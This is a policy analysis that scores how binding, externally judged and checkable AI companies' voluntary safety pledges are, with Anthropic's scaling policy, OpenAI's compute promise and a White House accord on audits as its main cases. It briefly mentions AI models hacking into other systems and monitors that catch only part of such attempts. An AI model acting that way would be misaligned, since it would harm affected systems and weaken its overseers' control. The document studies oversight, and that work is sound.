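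## Obligation: how firmly a company binds itself

Google and OpenAI kept their freedom of action through undefined terms. A company can also keep it openly, by writing exceptions into a promise. Suppose it promises to publish every safety test result within 30 days of release, "where we consider this appropriate". Readers know exactly what publishing would involve, but the company can decline every time without breaking its word. The obligation scale accounts for such qualifiers.

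### From legal duty to explicit denial

For Abbott and colleagues, obligation means legal obligation. A government that accepts one may not drop it because its preferences have changed, and if it breaks the rule it owes a remedy to those it has injured. It also has to defend itself in legal terms, by arguing about the text and its exceptions instead of simply appealing to its own interests. Their indicators of obligation run through six levels:

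| Level, strongest first | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional legal duty | A diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be" |
| Binding treaty with unspoken conditions | Political treaties that governments expect each other to drop if circumstances change |
| Legal duty with reservations, conditions or escape clauses | The UN climate convention, whose members may first consider their own development priorities |
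| Exhortation | Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
| Recommendations, and norms from bodies that cannot make law | The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies |
| Explicit denial of legal intent | The Helsinki Final Act |

The effect of an escape clause depends largely on who judges whether it applies. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with certain rights when "necessary in a democratic society", but a court supervises how they use the exception. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and nobody reviews that decision. Abbott and colleagues call such a clause self-judging. Even so, its drafters meant it as a constraint, because without it governments might have claimed a right to leave for any reason.

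Abbott and colleagues then rate obligation, precision and delegation as high or low, which gives eight types of arrangement. They list the types roughly from most to least legalized, with obligation counting most and precision least.

| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | The original European antitrust rules |
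| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| IV | Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven |

They warn against reading the order strictly. The European antitrust rules, for example, were vaguely worded but nearly as legalized as the trade rules.

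Voluntary AI pledges belong in the last two rows, with the precise ones in VII and the vague ones in VIII. They rank low because the companies made public statements without accepting legal liability or giving any outsider the authority to rule on them. Their being voluntary is not the reason, since contracts are also voluntary and courts enforce them. The six-level scale was built to compare treaties with declarations, so it barely distinguishes one pledge from another. All of them fall in the bottom two levels, and the promise to advance privacy ranks about the same as the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

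### A scale for promises without legal force

The scale in this report gives the top score to every legally enforceable commitment and uses the other three scores to separate the rest by wording. The examples are invented.

| Score | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aspires or recommends | "We will work toward letting outsiders test our models." |
| 1 | Undertakes, with exceptions that it judges itself | "We will let outsiders test our models, as appropriate." |
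| 2 | Undertakes without qualification, but without legal force | "We will let outsiders test every model before release." |
| 3 | Undertakes in a form that a court or regulator can enforce | The same sentence in a contract with a testing organization |

Coders need to check what follows the word "will", because it is often a weaker verb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the company's safety framework, has examples of each of the lower scores. Anthropic "will work toward" a practice of seeking outside reviews of its risk reports, which scores 0. It will obtain a review if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out important information, but Anthropic decides which models qualify as highly capable, so this scores 1. "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" scores 2.

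A condition does not by itself lower the score. "If the model passes this test, we will stop training" is a firm promise, and an outsider who learns the test result can tell whether the company should have stopped. The score falls to 1 when the condition depends on the company's own judgment, as in "if we determine that the risk is too high". An outsider can then argue that the judgment was wrong, but cannot easily argue that the company broke its promise.

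Coders also record whether and on what terms the company may amend or withdraw the promise. They keep this separate from the score because almost every AI company reserves the right to change its policies, and if that right lowered the score, nearly all the pledges would again cluster at the bottom. They still record it because leaving it out would make a promise look safer than it is, as the history of Anthropic's policy shows.

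### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pause scaling (building more capable systems) or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while the company studied the risk. Anthropic could decide that the test had been too cautious, but it would then have to design new tests and update the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training.

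That promise scores 2. The later versions are harder to score because Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a broader judgment. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed often. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that the trigger now depended on personal judgment. The critic had already doubted whether the first version was more than "a declared intent to act responsibly".

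Both points are fair, and the new wording scores 1. But version 2.2 guarded against convenient judgments. If the company could not make a good case that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It would then pause the training of any model at least as capable until the stricter security was in place.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The company now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

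- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

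If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" but not necessarily a delay.

The promise still scores 1 because its conditions depend on what the company believes, but the score does not reflect how much narrower the promise has become. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither situation applies and Anthropic has not promised to delay anything. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards when it could not tell how dangerous its model was, but under version 3.0 it has no duty to delay when it cannot tell how its competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

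In version 3.0, Anthropic binds itself more firmly to describing its risks than to stopping because of them. It promises regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. The promise to maintain the roadmap scores 2, but the goals score 0 because Anthropic calls them public targets on which it will grade its progress, "not hard commitments".

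### Why Anthropic changed it, and whether it should have

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out before it ended. Second, the political climate had turned toward competition and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND described the highest security standard in its report as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

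Anthropic also argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Downs and colleagues describe the same problem in their tariff model. On their account, an unconditional promise to stop was always likely to fail once keeping it became expensive.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who worked on the original idea in 2023, argues that the new version is more effective at reducing risk. It expresses doubt that either version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and calls for treating such policies as works in progress, not "sacred cows".

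Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had betrayed the trust of people who relied on the old wording. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the change as the loss of the company's core commitment. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so directly.

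In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models were dangerous, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous too. But the same document said that the board could change the policy. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, but these expectations did not limit what the board could do. International law has a comparable doctrine, under which an agreement may stop binding a country if important conditions change. Other countries can dispute such a claim, whereas Anthropic's board decides alone after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company.

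The competition argument is the strongest reason for a conditional promise, but it does not fully justify the conditions Anthropic chose. The company acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors moved ahead. It had also put the third-level safeguards in place on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. It could have kept the old promise as the default and suspended it only on clear evidence that a competitor was ignoring the risk. Instead, the new promise applies only on strong evidence that all competitors are careful, which is a much harder condition to meet. If every company adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others to act first.

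Anthropic could reply that a promise it expected to abandon would mislead the public more than a modest one. It says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favor, because a company that quietly weakened its thresholds would have kept its score and its reputation.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause even when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require it, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. By version 3.4, in July, the policy included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That statement scores 0 because a company that considers pausing and decides against it has done what it said.

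The rules for amending the policy have also loosened slightly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish any change before putting it into practice, but since version 3.0 it may publish a change on the day it takes effect. The amendment record for the promise to pause would read "yes, with board approval and same-day publication".

### Exceptions for a competitor's conduct

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

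Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect a month later, had a comparable footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

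OpenAI's conditions are stricter as written because they limit how far the company may lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's footnote set no such limit. But each company would judge for itself whether its conditions had been met. On the scale, a promise with either exception scores at most 1, even if the rest of the sentence is absolute.

In both documents the safeguards stay in place until the company finds that a competitor has behaved badly. Under version 3.0 Anthropic has no duty to delay until it finds either that it is ahead or that its competitors have behaved well. All three clauses depend on the company's judgment of its competitors, but a company that never investigated its competitors would be bound by the first two clauses and not by the third.

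### When other laws reach a voluntary promise

A promise with no legal force of its own can still create legal risk for the company that makes it. In the United States, this risk arises through three main routes, which differ in what they cover.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies for deceptive practices, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. No law had required Facebook to promise users that they could keep information private, but in 2011 the FTC accused it of making that promise and then letting others see the information. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

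The FTC's ban on deceptive practices is harder to apply to a safety pledge. The agency has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. A promise that a chatbot has passed certain safety tests might qualify, but few customers choose a chatbot because its maker would pause training in some future emergency. Vague promises also carry less legal risk for the company. Because the law punishes the deception and not the underlying conduct, a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did, is in a much stronger position than one that breaks it in secret.

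Securities law protects investors in a similar way, by prohibiting false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The firms' statements were about what they were already doing, whereas a promise about the future is usually fraudulent only if the company did not mean it when it made it.

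Courts have also been reluctant to treat statements of principle as facts. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over violations of an ethics code that he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it considered such a code aspirational. Courts would probably treat a pledge that scores 0 the same way, while an unqualified claim that a company follows its safety framework would be more open to legal challenge.

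These cases concerned privacy, advertising claims and an ethics code, and it remains unclear how a court would treat a broken promise to pause training. Neither body of law requires a company to do what it pledged, so neither raises a pledge to 3.

California's SB-53 comes closest to doing so. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek the fines mentioned earlier. Voluntary frameworks helped bring this law about. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. This fits Abbott and colleagues' observation that nonbinding texts can lead to harder ones.

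But the law does not automatically cover everything a company calls a safety policy. Anthropic handles legal requirements through separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. It also notes that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. Coders therefore have to check which document a promise appears in. A promise to pause in the compliance document could score 3, while the same words in the voluntary policy would score 2 at most, unless a court or the attorney general decided that the law covered both.

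This gives companies a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the framework that the state can enforce. SB-53 also lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so even a provision that scores 3 would carry a note that the company may amend it.

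## Delegation: who outside the company interprets and judges

The delegation scale measures how far a company has given others the power to interpret, check and judge its promise. When California's attorney general sues a company for ignoring its safety framework, a judge decides what the framework required. Hardly any outsider has that authority over a voluntary pledge. Google, for example, decided for itself what counted as a release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and critics could object but not overrule it.

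### Courts, administrators and advisers

For Abbott and colleagues, delegation is the extent to which the parties to an agreement authorize outsiders to carry out its rules, interpret them, settle disputes and possibly make new rules. They rank ways of settling disputes separately from ways of making and carrying out rules. In simplified form, their ranking for disputes is:

| Who settles the dispute, strongest first | Example |
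|---|---|
| A court whose rulings bind the parties | European Court of Justice |
| An arbitrator whose decision is binding | Tribunal for claims between the United States and Iran |
| An arbitrator whose decision is not binding | Panels under the old GATT |
| A mediator or conciliator | An option under the Law of the Sea Convention |
| The parties, by bargaining | Traditional diplomacy |

The other ranking runs from forums for negotiation at the bottom to bodies that issue and enforce binding regulations at the top. In between, bodies that publish their monitoring findings rank above those that keep them confidential. Abbott and colleagues explain that published findings act as an implicit sanction on any government that wants others to trust it.

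Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define the term more narrowly, as two or more states authorizing an international body to decide or act. They distinguish eight types of authority, including adjudication, regulation, monitoring and enforcement, and research and advice. They also argue that the extent of a delegation depends on the legal effect of what the body does and on how independent it is. Both points apply to company pledges. AI companies have mostly delegated monitoring and advice, so a coder needs to know whether the advice has any consequences and whether the adviser is independent enough to give unwelcome advice.

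Bradley and Kelley note that precise wording indicates more legalization but may indicate less delegation, because a detailed rule leaves its interpreter little to decide. For example, a company might promise that an outside panel will decide whether each model is "safe enough" to release. That promise is vague, but it gives the panel a lot of power. If the company instead promises that the panel will confirm that the company ran twelve listed tests, the promise is precise but gives the panel only clerical work. Coders should therefore read a low precision score together with the delegation score.

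### The scale

The examples are again invented.

| Score | Who judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | "We will test every model for dangerous capabilities." |
| 1 | The company, after consulting or informing outsiders | "We will discuss our test results with outside experts." |
| 2 | The company, after a named outsider has examined the matter and reported | "The UK AI Security Institute will test every model and report to our board before we decide on release." |
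| 3 | An outsider who can rule on the promise or require a change | "We will not release a model until the institute has approved it." |

An outsider is a person or body that the company does not control, so its employees and board do not count. To score 2, the company must name the outsider publicly, so that readers can check the outsider's competence and independence and the company cannot quietly appoint a replacement. To score 3, the company must also be unable to dismiss the outsider for an unwelcome ruling.

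Coders also record who chooses the outsider, who pays, and who sees the findings, separately from the score. Two arrangements that both score 2 can differ a lot on these points.

Voluntary pledges will rarely score 3. Abbott and colleagues observe that courts and similar bodies almost never receive strong authority over commitments that are not legally binding. Regulators such as the EU's AI Office can have that authority because a statute gives it to them.

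### The testing promised at Bletchley

In November 2023, at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, several companies agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before deployment. The promise scores 2 because it named a public body as the tester but left the release decision with the companies.

Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers had yet to provide this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The count covers less than six months, and a developer that launched nothing new in that time could have been slow to provide access without breaking its commitment. Even so, the episode showed that the institute could test only what the companies handed over and had no power to compel them, a weakness the score does not capture.

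Google followed the same pattern a year later, giving the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Testing at that stage can still find flaws for the company to fix, but it cannot inform the decision to release.

A company could strengthen the promise without giving the institute a veto by agreeing not to launch a model until the institute has had access to it for 30 days. The institute would still have no say in the outcome, so the promise would still score 2 for delegation, but withholding the model would delay the company's own launch. The problem at Bletchley was at least as much the missing trigger as the institute's lack of authority.

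The US government has since proposed a period of this length without making it a condition of release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June 2026 order "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The shorter period delays products less but gives testers a third of the time to find problems.

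This arrangement is hard to score because the administration kept the details confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing the models. Without it, nobody outside can tell whether reviewers report formally or what happens if they object, so a coder can justify at most a provisional 1. The government has good reason to keep secret the findings that might help someone misuse a model, but that reason hardly applies to the rules of the review, such as who conducts it and what the developer must do with the results.

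### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the administration's new term for AI. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

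1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
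4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives the reports, and ensures that the company fixes what they reveal.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". That is accurate for three of the four layers, since the controls, the internal team and the board committee all score 0 for delegation. The committee has the most power of the four and can insist on a repair. Its independent directors may well stand up to management, but they are still part of the company's own governance. The fourth layer, the auditor, is external but can only report.

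The auditor's layer scores 1 as written. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test, and created no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor. If a company publicly names its auditor, its score rises to 2.

The auditor also judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts by its models to break into other systems. If the monitor catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. The board committee would have to judge whether half is enough. The audit is still useful because a company can be wrong about its own controls. National Law Review calls the external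 evaluation the Accord's most interesting feature, since management should not be the only judge of whether its controls work.

The signatories made the promises more precise in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the dates that the White House announced after a meeting on December 3:

| Deadline | What the companies undertook |
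|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company is late, which was impossible in September. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standard to apply. The wording is weakest for the committee, the only body in the scheme that can order a change. Companies promise only to aim to hold the meeting, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise.

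### An industry body and embedded evaluators

Under the Accord, the companies will also meet to set standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that they agreed in December to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls.

A group of companies can in principle hold authority over its members. Bradley and Kelley count grants of power to collective bodies of states as delegation, and a forum whose majority could bind a dissenting member would be similar. But the signatories agreed only to coordinate, which scores 1. Competitors know the technology and have some reason to object if one of them is careless, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

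In its briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that joint standard-setting by competitors may also raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies might reduce this risk by letting an independent body write the standards, which would also increase delegation.

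Anthropic and OpenAI separately promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff could follow a model through training and notice problems that a tester with 30 days and a finished model would miss. The scale, however, gives less weight to access than to the right to report. The arrangement scores 1 if an unnamed evaluator advises the staff, 2 if a named one reports findings before the company decides, and 3 only if the evaluator can halt a training run or a release.

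Working closely with a company may make an evaluator less independent. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep working there may hesitate to write a damaging report, and may come to see problems as the staff do. The most important terms therefore include how long the appointment lasts, who can end it, and whether the evaluator may publish without permission.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

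Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Two people in the auditing business objected to the lack of rules for this. Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argued that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

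Both have a commercial interest, because rules about who may audit tend to favor established firms, but the problem they describe is real. One auditor could offer a six-month examination that may find serious faults, while another offers three weeks of interviews followed by a reassuring letter, and either would satisfy the Accord. A company planning to launch next month has reason to hire the second, and the first will lose business until it offers something similar.

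Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so an audit paid for by the client can still have value. In the United States, however, a separate oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and those auditors work to common accounting standards. AI audits have no comparable standards yet, but according to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

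Auditors would be more independent if a public body assigned them and collected their fees from the company. Testing by a government institute already comes close to this, since the company neither selects nor pays the tester. The institute therefore deserves more trust than an auditor the company hired, even though both can score 2. It still isn't entirely independent, because as long as access is voluntary, an institute that embarrasses a developer risks not receiving its next model.

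### Audits required by law

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits of AI developers from 2028. The main difference from the Accord is that developers cannot opt out. Under the Accord, a signatory that fires its auditor in 2027 without hiring another would face bad publicity but no penalty. The Illinois requirement scores 3 for obligation because it is law, while the Accord's promise of an auditor scores 2.

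An audit scores 2 for delegation if the auditor reports its findings and the company decides what to do about them, whether or not a statute requires the audit. It would score 3 if a regulator could order the company to change its controls based on the findings. A statute that requires audits without giving a regulator that power still guarantees that an auditor will examine the company, which the Accord does not.

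The Accord could influence how such laws work in practice. Its signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. The companies' auditors are due to start about a year before the Illinois requirement, so their practices may become the model for AI audits. If those first audits check little, lawmakers may find it harder to demand more.

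### When keeping the decision makes sense

There are good arguments for keeping delegation low. The companies that build frontier models know things about them that regulators and outside experts may not, as National Law Review notes, and few organizations can test such models well. A body with a veto but little expertise would probably approve whatever it received or block models for poor reasons. It might also insist on outdated tests, since companies would be selling the next generation of models by the time it had learned to assess the previous one.

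Current standards are vague, which is another reason for caution. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments' willingness to delegate often depends on whether they think the rules can constrain whoever receives the authority. There is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable in a frontier model, so an outsider with the power to forbid "unsafe" releases would have almost unlimited discretion. A company could reasonably refuse to grant that power.

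These arguments are strongest against a score of 3. They are much weaker against a 2, because an examiner who only reports cannot block a good model by mistake. The shortage of competent examiners is also partly a result of low delegation, and companies that cite it as a reason to exclude outsiders help prolong it. Testers learn by testing models, so an institute that waits months for access has less chance to learn.

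Some disputes about pledges also don't require technical expertise. Whether Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was a "release" depends on the meaning of that word and a few undisputed facts, so a retired judge could have settled it in an afternoon. Google could have promised to accept such a ruling on its reporting duties while keeping every decision about the safety of its models. That promise would have scored 3, and at worst Google would have had to publish a report a few weeks earlier than it wanted.

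## Verifiability: what an outsider can check

The verifiability scale measures whether outsiders can get the facts needed to judge if a promise was kept. A retired judge could have ruled on Google's launch because the dates were public, but for many other promises even a judge with full authority would have no facts to work from. Verifiability is separate from delegation because a promise can have a lot of one and none of the other.

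A company has sole authority over its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders who report flaws. It writes the rules, decides which reports deserve payment and can close the program at any time. But anyone can look up whether the program exists and what it covers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including whether each ran a public bounty program that covered its main model. OpenAI earned that point and Anthropic did not.

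The testing promised at Bletchley, by contrast, scored 2 for delegation, but the public could not see whether companies were handing over their models.

### Occurrence, adequacy and cause

Asking whether a company kept a promise can mean asking any of three things. For a bug bounty, they are:

- Occurrence: does the program exist?
- Adequacy: does it cover the newest models, pay enough to attract skilled people, and lead to repairs?
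- Cause: would the company have run it without the pledge?

An outsider can check that the program exists in a minute. A researcher can learn something about its adequacy by reporting a flaw and seeing whether the company pays for the report and fixes the flaw, but cannot see how the company handles everyone else's reports. It is hardest to establish whether the commitment caused the company to create the program, because the evidence is in plans the company made before it signed.

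Outsiders can easily credit a pledge with something it did not cause. The White House commitments cover the security of model weights, and eight of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index disclosed how they prevent theft of theirs. But Wan and colleagues report that the Index led some companies to publish this information. The verifiability scale therefore covers only whether outsiders can check that a promised action occurred and was adequate, while the effective cost scale covers whether the pledge caused it.

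### The scale

The invented examples all concern the labeling of AI-generated images.

| Score | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the promise names nothing to observe | "We will take the labeling of images seriously." |
| 1 | Only what the company says | "Our staff will check before each release that labels work." |
| 2 | That a public document or behavior exists | "We will publish our policy on labeling images." |
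| 3 | Whether the conduct is adequate, by independent testing | "Every image our models make will carry a mark that our free public tool can detect." |

Anyone can test the last promise by making a hundred images, cropping them and running the tool.

Coders score the conduct that the company promised, even if it has published a document about that conduct. A promise to publish a security policy scores 2, while a promise to keep model weights secure scores 1. The promise to secure the weights still scores 1 after the company publishes a policy, because the policy does not show what the company does internally.

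A promise scores 3 if an inspector whom the company does not control can examine the conduct and publish a conclusion, even if the examination is private and the evidence stays secret. An inspector who may report only to the company adds nothing to the score, because the public learns nothing new.

A vague promise usually scores low on this scale too, because nobody knows what to look for, but even a precise promise can be impossible to check.

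### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It opened the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by promising to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialized chips. Further down, OpenAI spread the amount "over the next four years" and said that it expected "many teams to contribute".

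The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that its budget had never come close to 20 percent and that management had repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

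These sources were anonymous, but Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent.

That summer a group of senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated this in a post that appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. The wording changed each time:

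| Statement | 20 percent of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured by that date | Controlling superintelligent AI | Four years |
| Reply to senators, summer 2024 | Computing power secured by July 2023 | AI safety | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

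Safety is a much broader category than controlling superintelligence. It could include stopping a current chatbot from giving dangerous advice, which OpenAI would need to do anyway to sell its products.

Even so, the press accounts do not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and therefore owed alignment research 20 units by July 2027. If it spent them evenly over the four years, alignment research would have received a little over 4 units by the time the team closed. The team would have been on schedule with far less than 20 percent of the secured computing power. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2026, the 5 units due that year would be 1 percent of its annual use.

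The refused requests make it hard to believe that the team received what most readers of the announcement expected. But the wording let OpenAI leave most of the spending until the end of the four years, which are not yet over. Even then, outsiders will have only OpenAI's own account of whether it kept the promise, so the promise scores 1.

Leaks are not a dependable check, even though outsiders did learn something here because people talked to a reporter. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and departing employees had been signing agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares from anyone who criticized it. Altman said that the company had never done so and was changing the paperwork. OpenAI then told the senators that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms unless they bound both sides. Protecting employees who speak out makes every promise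 somewhat easier to check, but the score should not depend on whether someone is willing to take that risk.

OpenAI could have made the promise much easier to check by publishing the amount in chip-hours, a yearly schedule and a definition of the work that counted. Other developers disclose comparable information. The 2025 Index asked how companies divide computing power among the teams that build and release their main model, and IBM, Writer and DeepSeek gave adequate answers. OpenAI earned no points on any of the Index's nine questions about computing.

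A published breakdown would still come from the company. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, along with other tests, to set shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI published the figures, but a limit based on such figures would rest on each company's own measurements.

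### Security that companies cannot show in public

OpenAI could have published its computing budget at some commercial cost. Companies have a better reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, because a detailed description would help a thief. This is especially true of insider-threat programs, which try to stop employees and contractors from stealing or leaking what they have access to. A program might raise an alarm when someone copies unusually large files, but an employee who knows the threshold can copy smaller ones.

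The absence of reported thefts is also a poor guide to how well a company protects its model weights. The company may have excellent security, nobody may have tried to steal the weights, or a thief may have copied them unnoticed, since copying leaves the originals in place.

Many companies could still disclose more than they have. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing on their commitment to secure model weights by the end of 2024. The eight developers that later satisfied the Index included Anthropic and Google, both of which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. But a list of safeguards shows only that the company says it has them, so a promise to secure weights stays at 1 unless someone can inspect the safeguards.

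### What private inspection could add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

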